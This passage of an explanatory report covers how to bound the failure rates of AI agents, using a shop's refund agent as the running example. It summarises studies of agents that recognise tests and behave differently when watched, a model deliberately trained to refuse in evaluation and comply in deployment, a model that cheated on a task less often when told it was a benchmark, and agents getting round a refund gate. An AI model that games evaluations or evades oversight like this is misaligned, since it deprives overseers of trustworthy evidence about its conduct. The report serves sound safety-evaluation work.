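Real agents fall between this extreme and full independence. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 50 tasks and found that the share whose results varied between runs ranged from 18 per cent for the model GPT-Sol to 46 per cent for Sonnet. On a larger set of 87 tasks, 78 per cent of the variance in Sonnet's scores came from differences between tasks and the rest from differences between runs of the same task. Adding a new task would therefore usually improve an estimate of Sonnet's average score more than rerunning an old one.

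The reruns also tended to score lower where the benchmark had recorded a success and higher where it had recorded a failure. These differences almost cancelled out in the average, so the benchmark's overall score was about right even though many individual results didn't repeat. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) likewise found that the agent finished in some runs but not in others for 42 per cent of the combinations of agent set-up and task it tested.

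### Ten failures at each of four milestones

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study how to extrapolate from a clean record on single attempts to a long series of attempts. They look at tests of dangerous abilities, such as acquiring computing resources without permission, where success is the unwanted outcome. Agents rarely complete such a task from start to finish, so evaluators divide it into milestones and run the agent a few times from a prepared state before each one. If every attempt fails, the result is a *clean sheet*.

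The paper reanalyses a test that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. Two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. The goal is to claim, with 97.5 per cent confidence, that an agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the whole task. The same 40 failures support this claim for very different numbers of attempts, depending on what a failure costs the agent:

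| After a failed attempt, the agent | Attempts for which the claim holds |
|---|---|
| goes back to the start of the task | 169 |
| keeps every milestone it has passed | 10 |

An attempt here is one try at one milestone. A computer-assisted proof raises the first figure to 185.

Both figures in the table come from the case where the agent has the same chance *p* at every milestone. The highest chance that 40 failures leave plausible at 97.5 per cent confidence is

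$$p = 1-0.025^{1/40} \approx 0.088.$$

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row to complete the task. The probability that any given four attempts all succeed is *p*⁴, or about 0.00006. A streak of four can start at *B* − 3 places in a series of *B* attempts, so the chance of completing the task is at most (*B* − 3)*p*⁴. This bound stays below 1 per cent up to *B* = 169.

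If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs four successes in total, however many failures come between them. The chance of at least four successes is 0.8 per cent in 10 attempts and 1.2 per cent in 11, so the claim no longer holds once the agent makes 11 attempts.

A fraudster targeting the refund agent might also have to pass several milestones: be authenticated as someone else, persuade the agent that the kettle arrived broken, obtain an exception to the time limit, and have the refund paid. If every new conversation starts from nothing, a fraudster refused at the third milestone has to repeat the first two. If the agent saves a note such as "customer reported damage, claim accepted", the fraudster can continue from there next time. Adding memory to the agent could therefore weaken the claim that the shop's old tests support, even if the agent's chance of being fooled at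 each milestone stays the same.

The calculation requires that the agent's chance of reaching each milestone never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. This would not hold if the agent learned from its failures or if a hidden factor made all the attempts succeed together. Every route the agent could take to the goal must also include every milestone.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between the test and real use the *transport assumption*, and the test doesn't check it. The prepared states may differ from the ones an agent reaches by itself. For example, an evaluator might give the agent a tidy folder of files when the agent's own earlier work would have left a more useful one. The paper cites Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates based on milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. More failures from the same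 prepared states would tighten the bound but wouldn't make those states more realistic.

### Measures of consistency and confidence

A failure rate doesn't show whether the failures are always on the same requests or whether anyone could have seen them coming. Rabanser and colleagues designed twelve measures to cover these and related questions:

| Group | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and costs across repeated runs |
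| Robustness | accuracy with and without tool faults, changed data formats, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | the agent's stated confidence and its actual success, in three different ways |
| Safety | how often the agent violates constraints, and how serious the violations are |

The study ran each task five times, setting the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. There were 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. It left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

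The 15 models became much more accurate over two years of releases, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on the general ones. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run. The order of their actions varied more than the types of action they took, which matters for rules like R1 that depend on order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

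Five runs per task give only a rough estimate of consistency. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0 for consistent outcomes, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because chance makes the results look more alike than the agent's true success rate implies. Five runs are also too few to tell us much about rare failures. Even if all 130 customer-service runs had been independent and free of failures, a failure rate as high as 2.3 per cent would still have been plausible.

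Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for a related reason. An agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent would still have a good average score.

The predictability measures include *calibration* and *discrimination*, which are easy to confuse. Calibration is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent is right in about 80 per cent of the cases where it reports 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates successes from failures. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time and always reports 90 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination mostly improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general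 tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

In later work with several of the same researchers, the agents did poorly on both measures. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents built on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 on reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code. The researchers ran each agent five more times and asked it afterwards how confident it was. The agents succeeded in 93 per cent of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1 per cent. Their confidence was lower when more commands had failed during the run, but the number of failed commands had no correlation with whether the final answer was right.

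In this small sample, the more accurate agents were also more consistent. This partly follows from their high success rates, since the results of an agent that nearly always succeeds can't vary much.

None of the five agents' confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than random guessing. If the refund agent's ratings were equally uninformative, having a person review its least confident refunds would catch no more wrong refunds than reviewing the same number chosen at random.

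## Why past behaviour may not carry over to new situations

A failure rate from last month's runs predicts next month's only if the runs keep coming from the same distribution. Three things can prevent that:

- **The customers or the surrounding systems change.** A fraudster publishes a script that works on the refund agent, or the order database starts returning dates in another format.
- **The shop changes the agent.** It installs a new language model, rewrites the instructions or adds a tool.
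- **The agent recognises a test.** If it is more careful in tests than with real customers, the test runs were never representative, even on the day the shop collected them.

### Equal failure rates, different agents

Suppose 1 per cent of the shop's requests come from people who aren't entitled to a refund. Most of these (0.9 per cent of all requests) are late claims, like the one for the two-year-old kettle, and the other 0.1 per cent are false claims of damage. Two new agents, C and D, handle them differently:

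| | Late claims paid | False damage claims paid | Wrong refunds now | Wrong refunds if false damage claims rise to 5% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | none | all | 0.1% | 5% |
| Agent D | 1 in 9 | none | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Agents C and D have the same failure rate today, and a larger test on today's customers would not show a difference. Once customers learn that the shop accepts any story about a broken kettle, C will cost the shop fifty times as much as D.

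Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) describe the problem formally in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*. A score *M* fails to identify a property φ if two agents can have the same score but differ in φ. They propose adding a second measurement, taken from the agents' actions, that differs whenever φ does. For C and D, measuring the share of each type of false claim that each agent pays would be enough.

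Cherep and colleagues give the invented example of a customer-service agent that offers compensation, such as a full refund, as soon as anyone complains. It earns the same "satisfied" ratings as an agent that asks questions and works out a solution, but it may encourage opportunistic complaints. They suggest giving such agents complaints of varying difficulty and counting the turns in each conversation. If the count never changes, the agent is probably following a script. However, someone must first think of what to measure, and a shop that has never considered false damage claims won't count them separately.

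### Causal models that agree on everything observed

Sometimes no way of splitting the records would reveal the difference. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that chooses the decision with the best expected result according to its internal causal model of the world. An observer sees the agent's situations, decisions and results, but not the model. To help the observer, the paper also assumes *grounding*, which means that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions match what happens in the environment where it was observed.

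Their example is a medical agent that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A blood-pressure marker, *Z*, is either 0 or 1. The observer knows how patients do under each treatment:

| | *Z* = 1, does well | *Z* = 1, does badly | *Z* = 0, does well | *Z* = 0, does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

Now every patient starts taking a second drug that sets *Z* to 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both reproduce every number above but give opposite answers about what happens next:

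| | Do well on treatment 0 | Do well on treatment 1 | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% | treatment 1 |
| Second model | 80% | 40% | treatment 0 |

The models make different predictions for the 60 per cent of patients who used to have *Z* = 0, because nobody has seen those patients with *Z* = 1. More records from before the drug wouldn't help to choose between the models.

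The records do set some limits. The drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent who already had *Z* = 1. All of them do well on treatment 1 and half do well on treatment 0. The other 60 per cent might all do well or all do badly. So the overall success rate is between 0.4 and 1.0 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The advantage Δ that the agent sees in treatment 1 therefore satisfies

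$$0.4-0.8=-0.4\ \le\ \Delta\ \le\ 1.0-0.2=0.8.$$

This range includes both positive and negative values, so the agent might choose either treatment. An observer can rule out a decision if the agent would reject it under every causal model that fits the observations. An agent is *weakly predictable* after a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. The medical agent is neither, because the observer can't rule out either treatment.

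It would be predictable if the drug had changed *Z* for fewer patients. Suppose 90 per cent of patients already had *Z* = 1, and that 80 per cent of all patients on treatment 1 both had *Z* = 1 and did well, compared with 20 per cent of those on treatment 0. After the change, treatment 1 would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time and treatment 0 at most 30 per cent, so the observer could rule out treatment 0.

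The limits also depend on the assumptions. The table gives the lowest possible advantage of each treatment over the other, where −1 means that the records say nothing:

| Assumption | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's beliefs match the records exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs may differ from the records by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a stand-in goal, which it counts as met in at least 90% of cases where the patient does well | −0.64 | −0.82 |
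| Instead of the drug, a new population in which 90% have *Z* = 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| The agent knows that *Z* has changed but not how | −1 | −1 |

Observing the agent in several environments tightens the limits, as does reliable knowledge of what causes what. For example, suppose only careful customers with genuine claims have sent the shop photos of the damage so far, and the agent has paid them. It may have paid because of the photos or because of the details in their messages. Before requiring them from everyone, the shop can ask a random sample of customers for photos and see what the agent does.

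These are worst-case limits over every model that fits the behavioural record, and they don't imply that all such models are equally likely. A shop that knows how its agent was built may have good reasons from outside that record to expect one choice over another. The theory also assumes that the agent always picks the option it judges best. Bellot and colleagues show that an agent that does so only approximately is harder to predict.

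### When a test can't distinguish two agents

A test is itself an environment that can differ from real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that tests of behaviour can't establish how an agent behaves elsewhere, given three premises:

1. The test covers a finite set of situations.
2. Agents can respond to signs that they are in a test.
3. Two possible agents behave identically in the tested situations but differently in others.

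No analysis of the test results can then distinguish the two agents. The first two premises are easy to accept, since every test is finite and a language model can respond to anything in its input. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third premise and follows from it almost immediately. The argument does not establish how often ordinary training produces an agent that passes the tests and then behaves differently.

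In the first of Santos-Grueiro's two demonstrations, simulated agents crossed a grid containing lava. Every test layout had guardrails, but only half of the layouts used afterwards did. In testing, a cautious agent failed in 0.009 per cent of episodes, and an agent programmed to take shortcuts when it saw few guardrails failed in 0.008 per cent. Afterwards, the cautious agent failed in 0.024 per cent of episodes and the shortcut-taking agent in 48.4 per cent. The 48.4 per cent rate follows from the design, because that agent took its shortcut whenever the guardrails were missing.

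In the second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output "refuse" when its instructions described an evaluation and "comply" when they described deployment. The model did this perfectly on new requests, but it gave the intended answer only 15.9 per cent of the time when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. The experiment shows that someone can easily train a model on purpose to behave differently during evaluation. It is weak evidence that training would produce this behaviour by accident, because every training example rewarded it.

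A shop can also get round the theorem by investigating a random sample of live refunds, chosen after the conversations have ended. Premise 3 then fails, because it requires the tested situations to differ from real ones. Nothing in a conversation can reveal whether the shop will check it, so an agent that behaves worse with real customers will behave worse in the sample too, and the usual confidence bounds apply. But the shop gets this evidence only after real customers have dealt with the agent.

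For tests before deployment, Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ. If *I* is the mutual information between what the agent sees and whether it is in a test (a measure of how much its input gives away), the probability of any given behaviour can differ between tests and real use by at most

$$\sqrt{2I}.$$

When the input fully reveals whether the agent is being tested, *I* is about 0.69 and the limit is above 1, so it rules out nothing. Guaranteeing that the rate of wrong refunds differs by no more than 1 percentage point would require an *I* below 0.00005. A test in which every customer is called "Test User" will have a far higher *I* than that.

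### How models behave when they recognise a test

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family.

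A model may recognise a test when asked without behaving differently because of it, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that models refused more and got inflated safety scores when their written reasoning mentioned a test. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which only 5 of 25 models had a gap above 1 per cent in how often they complied with requests.

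In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested smaller open-weight models on harmful requests, with and without an added sentence that framed the request differently. The added sentence made a statistically significant difference in 21 of 140 combinations of model and wording. On average, models complied with 18.0 per cent of the original requests, 13.2 per cent when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 per cent when told that the situation was real. These averages don't fit well with the paper's conclusion that test scores overstate safety, because the models were at least as cautious when told that the situation was real as when told about a grader.

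Tests can also make an agent look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the correct objective of the evaluation shifted the rate substantially, and telling it a wrong objective shifted the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

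The newest models may respond more strongly to being told that a task is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post by peralice (2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

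Developers have started to publish how often models recognise tests. Anthropic reports significant rates for its Mythos 5 model and adds that the model doesn't always say so when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that the company linked internal signs of test recognition to a choice Mythos 5.2 made in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. Without such an estimate, the shop couldn't correct its test results, because it wouldn't know whether to adjust the failure rate up or down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model too often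 mentioned being tested.

### Replaying old runs under a new gate

When the shop itself makes the change, it knows what is about to be different and can ask how much its old records still establish. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, give a procedure for this. Suppose the shop wants to lower the limit for refunds without approval from $500 to $300. It replays each recorded run up to the first step where the new gate would act differently from the old one. There are three possible results:

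- The gates never differ, as in a run with one $64 refund. The recorded outcome stands.
- The new gate would end the run. The shop decides how to count a run that stops there, and includes any harm already done.
- The new gate would refuse the action and let the agent continue. The record can't show what the agent would have done next, so the shop has to rerun the rest from a saved copy of that moment, or accept a wide range of possible outcomes.

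Zhao and colleagues tested this with 7,200 recorded runs of a coding agent in an isolated environment, where harm meant an action that broke a written policy. They considered two gates that refuse risky actions and let the agent try again. The lenient gate would have stepped in during 14 per cent of the runs and the strict one during 41 per cent. The records alone put the harm rate between 24.4 and 34.5 per cent for the lenient gate and between 10.0 and 45.1 per cent for the strict one. They then compared several ways of getting a single figure:

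| How the estimate treats a run after a refusal | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| The run stops | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| The refused action disappears and the rest happens as recorded | 31.1% | 19.0% |
| The gate has no effect | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| The agent continues from a saved copy | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| **Harm rate with the gate actually running** | **28.8%** | **16.5%** |

The shortcuts are biased in predictable directions. Counting a refusal as the end of the run misses the harm agents do when they try again. Dropping only the refused action keeps later steps that the agent might not have taken after a refusal. The bias can reverse a decision. With a limit of 25 per cent on harm and a minimum of 37 per cent on task success, the live runs supported the strict gate and ruled out the lenient one, but treating refusals as stops and accepting the estimates as they stood would have led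 to the opposite choice.

Continuing from saved copies led to the right decision on both gates, although in all four comparisons the estimate was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points below the live harm rate. It used 15 per cent as many agent calls as running both gates live on every task, but this reduction depends on already having the records and saved copies. A shop also can't return a real customer to an earlier point in a conversation, so it would need a simulated customer to finish it.

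The starting point also affects how often an agent breaks the rules. In another experiment, a second agent took over a workspace from a first. The second agent broke the policy in 11.5 per cent of these handovers, but in 17.8 per cent of runs when Zhao and colleagues tested it from a clean workspace. The transport assumption of milestone tests failed here, because the artificial clean start made the agent look worse.

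Replay also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't react to the new gate before the gate acts. Announcing a gate in the agent's prompt broke the second assumption. The gate then ended 181 of 400 runs, compared with 153 when the prompt didn't mention it, although harm occurred in 10 runs in each case.

A new language model is a much bigger change. Zhao and colleagues gave a replacement model the same inputs and random seeds as in 99 recorded runs, and it reproduced none of them, while the original model reproduced all 99. The replacement might still have had the same harm rate, since different steps can lead to equally good results, but nobody could tell from the old records, so the shop would need to run new tests after changing models.

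### What a gate still guarantees, and what late detection costs

As long as its assumptions remain true, the proof of R1 and R2 holds even if the model or the customers change, or if the agent behaves well only in tests. Connecting a new gift-card tool directly to the agent would violate those assumptions, because money could then leave without passing through the gate. The gate also doesn't stop wrong refunds under $500, so the shop still has to watch for an increase in them.

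Monitoring after deployment can detect such a rise, but only after some wrong refunds have gone out. Suppose a model update turns agent A into agent B overnight. At 10,000 requests a month, wrong refunds rise from about $20 to $2,000 a day. The shop investigates a random 1 in 100 requests and raises the alarm when it finds two wrong refunds among its latest 100 checks. With A, a month's checks have only a 0.5 per cent chance of including two wrong refunds. With B, the shop selects the second wrong refund for investigation after about six days on average. If each investigation takes two weeks, the alarm comes on about day 20, when the shop has lost about $40,000.

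A smaller rise takes longer to find. If the rate of wrong refunds goes up to 1 in 100, they cost the shop $200 a day, but the second one takes about two months to enter the sample. The average loss by then is $12,000 in both cases, because the shop checks one request in 100 and so pays about 100 wrong refunds for each one it samples. Checking more requests reduces this loss, and investigating faster reduces the loss during the investigation. If a single failure would do irreversible damage, such as exposing the customer database, the shop needs a gate that prevents the action, because an alarm would come too late.

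When the shop makes the change itself, it can limit the loss by giving the new model only 5 per cent of requests at first and investigating all of them. An agent with B's failure rate would then lose $100 a day and make its second wrong refund on about the second day. If the investigation took two weeks, the total loss would be about $1,500 instead of $40,000. This trial doesn't protect the shop from a change in its customers, because a new fraud script works on all the requests at once.

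## Combining proofs, records and failure rates in regulated sectors

A shop may have a proof about its gate, a log of labelled runs and an estimate of how often the agent pays wrong refunds. It can combine them into one figure by working through the ways an unwanted outcome could happen. If the outcome breaks no written rule, it is a permitted error. If it breaks one, either the action never passed through the gate or the gate had a wrong label, for example because it read a $620 refund as $62. The proof rules out the remaining possibility, that the gate had the right labels and still allowed the violation.

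The chance of an unwanted outcome is therefore at most the sum of three chances. With invented but plausible figures for one run, these are a bypassed gate, a mislabelled violation and a permitted error:

$$0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.0111.$$

The sum is a valid upper limit even if the three events tend to happen together, because counting a run twice can only make the total too high. The true figure is also at least the chance of a permitted error, so it lies between 0.01 and 0.0111.

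If the shop extended the proof to the software that isolates the agent, it would remove the first term completely, but the total would fall only from 0.0111 to 0.0110. Halving the rate of permitted errors instead would lower the total to 0.0061.

| Term | Value | Where the shop could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Gate bypassed | 0.0001 | Mostly an assumption. About 30,000 clean runs would support it, but only for an agent that doesn't look for new ways round the gate |
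| Violation mislabelled | 0.001 | A measurement, from runs that staff read and label by hand |
| Permitted error | 0.01 | A measurement, from a random sample of refunds that staff investigate |

Uncertainty also adds up. If each of the three values is a 95 per cent upper confidence bound, each has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so the total has up to a 15 per cent chance of being too low. To be 95 per cent confident in the total, the shop needs about 98.3 per cent confidence in each term. For the permitted errors, that requires about 410 clean investigated runs instead of 300.

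The sum also counts all unwanted outcomes as equally bad. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $60, but an agent that gets round the gate costs it $50,000. At 10,000 requests a month, the shop should expect 100 permitted errors costing $6,000 in total and one bypass costing $50,000. It should then close the routes round the gate first, although bypasses make up less than 1 per cent of unwanted outcomes.

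### A contract for each layer

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose a more general version of this sum in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026). As in ContrAgent, each part of the system gets a contract with an assumption and a guarantee, but this contract also includes a probability that the guarantee holds. The parts form a chain, with each part's guarantee supplying the next part's assumption.

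Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water where needed and leave resting residents alone. Three layers check the robot's plan:

- The *user layer* compares the plan with the instructions and the home's policies before the robot observes anything. It would reject a visit during rest hours.
- The *operational layer* uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is in conditions for which it has been certified. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way.
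- The *functional layer* limits the robot's speed and force while it moves, and stops it if a resident steps into the corridor.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a safe design needs at least three layers, because each check needs information that doesn't yet exist when the previous check is made. They accept that a single component could make all three checks in order, but they would count it as three layers with hidden boundaries, so it's hard to see what could be a counterexample. Their practical argument, that an auditor can test three separate layers independently, is better. A refund agent has no physical body, so it would have little use for the third layer as they describe it.

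They illustrate the arithmetic with success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers:

| Calculation | Chance that all three guarantees hold |
|---|---|
| Subtract the three failure rates from 1 | 0.770 |
| Add back the chance that each pair of layers fails together | 0.830 |
| Then subtract the chance that all three fail together | 0.826 |
| Multiply each layer's success rate, given that the earlier layers succeeded | 0.857 |
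| Multiply the three separate success rates, as if the layers were independent | 0.787 |

The first row is the shop's sum in another form. The second row is higher than the exact figure in the third row, so it can't be a lower bound, although Bensalem and colleagues present it as a tighter one. Adding back all three pairs counts a run as safe when every layer fails. Adding back only two would give a valid lower bound of 0.81.

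The third and fourth rows should both be exact, but they differ. The fourth implies that the user and operational layers fail together in 4.3 per cent of runs, while the third assumes 2 per cent. The inputs therefore can't all describe the same robot. Bensalem and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and drew them loosely from tests of other systems.

One of their calculations does apply to the shop. If the operational layer's success rate drops to 0.75, the bound in the first row falls from 0.770 to 0.62. Raising the other two layers' success rates to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73. As with the refund agent, the largest failure rate limits the total, however much the other parts improve.

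Nobody has yet shown how to estimate these probabilities reliably for an agent. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step depends on the steps before it, that several layers may rely on the same language model, and that replacing the model means estimating all the probabilities again. The contracts also don't cover whether the agent completes its task, so a layer that blocks every action would meet its safety guarantee.

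### Agents that fail together

A common way to reduce permitted errors is to have a second agent review the first one's work. If each misses 1 wrong refund in 100 requests, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one only once in 10,000 requests. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested whether agents' mistakes are independent.

The contracts contain hard rules, which the agent must never break, and soft rules, which it may break if it recovers within a set number of steps. For the shop, R1 would be a hard rule, and "keep replies under 100 words" could be a soft one. Compliance at each step is the share of the rules that hold. An agent meets the contract at level *p* if it has at least probability *p* of breaking no hard rule during the session, and also at least probability *p* of recovering in time whenever its compliance with the soft rules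 drops too low.

A separate *drift* score measures how far the agent has moved from its usual behaviour:

$$D = 0.6 \times (\text{weighted share of rules broken}) + 0.4 \times \text{JSD}.$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the agent's recent mix of actions with a reference mix. It is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have no actions in common. Suppose the agent normally sends 5 per cent of refunds to a human and pays the rest at once, and the share sent to a human then rises to 30 per cent. The JSD between the two mixes is about 0.085, so if the agent breaks no rules, the drift score is only 0.034. A sixfold increase in the share sent to a human therefore barely raises the score, and the mix counts a refund for a two-year-old kettle as an ordinary refund. The score's weights are default settings. The paper also models mathematically how drift develops over time, but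 none of its experiments tests that model.

The main experiment used 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code scored the answers, so a judging model couldn't introduce shared errors. One agent did part of each task and handed it to a second. The first always ran on the model mistral-small-24b, while the second ran on one of three models, with 6,000 tasks for each pair:

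| Model for the second agent | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both would fail if independent | Both failed | Share of tasks with any failure in which both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90.0% |
| A smaller model from the same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 73.6% |
| A model from another company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79.4% |

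In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can cause the second one's, but Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller tests where the agents never saw each other's output. Using a different model weakened the link between failures in every arrangement they tried. Whether that model came from the same company made no consistent difference.

Even different models failed together far more often than they would have by chance, probably because some tasks are hard for all of them. So a reviewer built on another model should help, but a shop still can't multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a weaker one, because the smaller model failed much more often.

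Whether it is dangerous to multiply two agents' rates as if they were independent depends on the design. If both agents have to succeed, assuming independence is too pessimistic. It predicts that both agents in the same-model pair will succeed on 38.1 per cent of tasks, but they did so on 59.7 per cent. The assumption is too optimistic when the second agent is there to catch the first one's errors, which is the usual reason for adding a reviewer.

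Suppose the refund agent and its reviewer each fail on 1 per cent of requests. If the overlap is 90 per cent, meaning that both fail on 90 per cent of the requests where either fails, then both would fail on about 0.95 per cent of all requests, and the reviewer would be nearly useless. The overlap may be smaller for better models. In a side test with grok-4.5 as the first agent, which failed on 1.7 per cent of tasks, the overlap was 29 per cent. At that overlap, the refund agent and its reviewer would both fail on about 0.45 per cent of requests. This is less than half the refund agent's own failure rate, but 45 times the 0.01 per cent expected if the two failed independently.

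### A reliability floor without independence

Adding up failure rates does not require assuming that failures are independent, but it is only useful when the rates are small. If four agents each succeed 75 per cent of the time, their failure rates add up to 100 per cent, so the sum does not guarantee a combined success rate above zero.

Bhardwaj and colleagues learn more from the data by also measuring how often agents succeed together. Four agents can produce 16 patterns of success and failure on a task. A program searches all the ways of assigning probabilities to these patterns that fit the measurements, allowing for sampling error, and finds the lowest probability that all four agents succeed. This is a lower bound on the system's reliability at 95 per cent confidence.

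One test used 717 tasks that four agents had all attempted. Each agent's success rate and the rates for every pair gave a floor of 24.6 per cent for the share of tasks on which all four succeeded. Adding the rates for every group of three raised the floor to 41.2 per cent. The true share was 53.3 per cent.

When the same tasks have gone through the whole system, though, it is simpler and better to count how often all four agents succeeded and calculate an ordinary confidence bound, as the paper also recommends. Here that would give a lower bound of about 50 per cent. The search is useful when a team has tested its agents in pairs or threes and has never run the complete system, but it becomes impractical for large systems because every extra agent doubles the number of patterns.

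Fitting a standard statistical model of how failures cluster, as an alternative to the search, can produce a floor that is too high. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a case in which such a model matched every individual and pairwise rate but was wrong about how often three components succeeded together. Its floor was supposed to be at or below the true reliability in 95 per cent of tests, but this held in only 36 per cent of tests with 250 tasks and 1 per cent of tests with 2,000. More data made the floor more precise but didn't correct the model's error, much as more runs don't fix a Markov chain with badly chosen states. The floor from the search was valid in all 1,600 tests.

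A lower bound of this kind applies only to the tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents tested. It also covers only the contract's terms, so it leaves out errors the contract permits. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish enforcing a contract from certifying how often an agent meets it, and write that "neither implies the other".

### Why testing can't establish aviation's targets

The shop can measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Aircraft makers have to meet targets that are far too low for that. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains where they come from. A catastrophic failure, one that prevents an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely, should not happen in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Suppose there are 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which makes about 10 million hours. If each has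 10 systems with 10 possible catastrophic failures, each failure must have a rate of about

$$\frac{1}{10^7 \times 100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}.$$

The targets for the next two levels of severity are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ per hour.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test software with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. On average, a tester running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years for a failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years.

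One of the two shortcuts they consider is to find and fix bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. In one test program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But if the true rate of joint failures were 10⁻⁵ per hour, a year of testing would most likely still show none, and the engineers would take this as support for independence. Checking the assumption properly would take as long as testing the whole system.

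Butler and Finelli describe an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs. Far more failures coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently. The 2026 results for language models show the same pattern.

Their argument depends on how much testing fits into the available time. A flight-control program processes at least ten inputs a second. If a program made only one decision a day, and a tester could run each decision in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take about 1.3 years. The refund agent is closer to this second case, and its target is much less strict. A shop therefore can't use aviation's reason for not measuring a failure rate.

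### What aviation asks for instead

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C. It assigns each piece of software a level from A to E according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft, as Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain in *Explicate ’78*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Level A is the most critical, and software at Level E has no objectives to meet.

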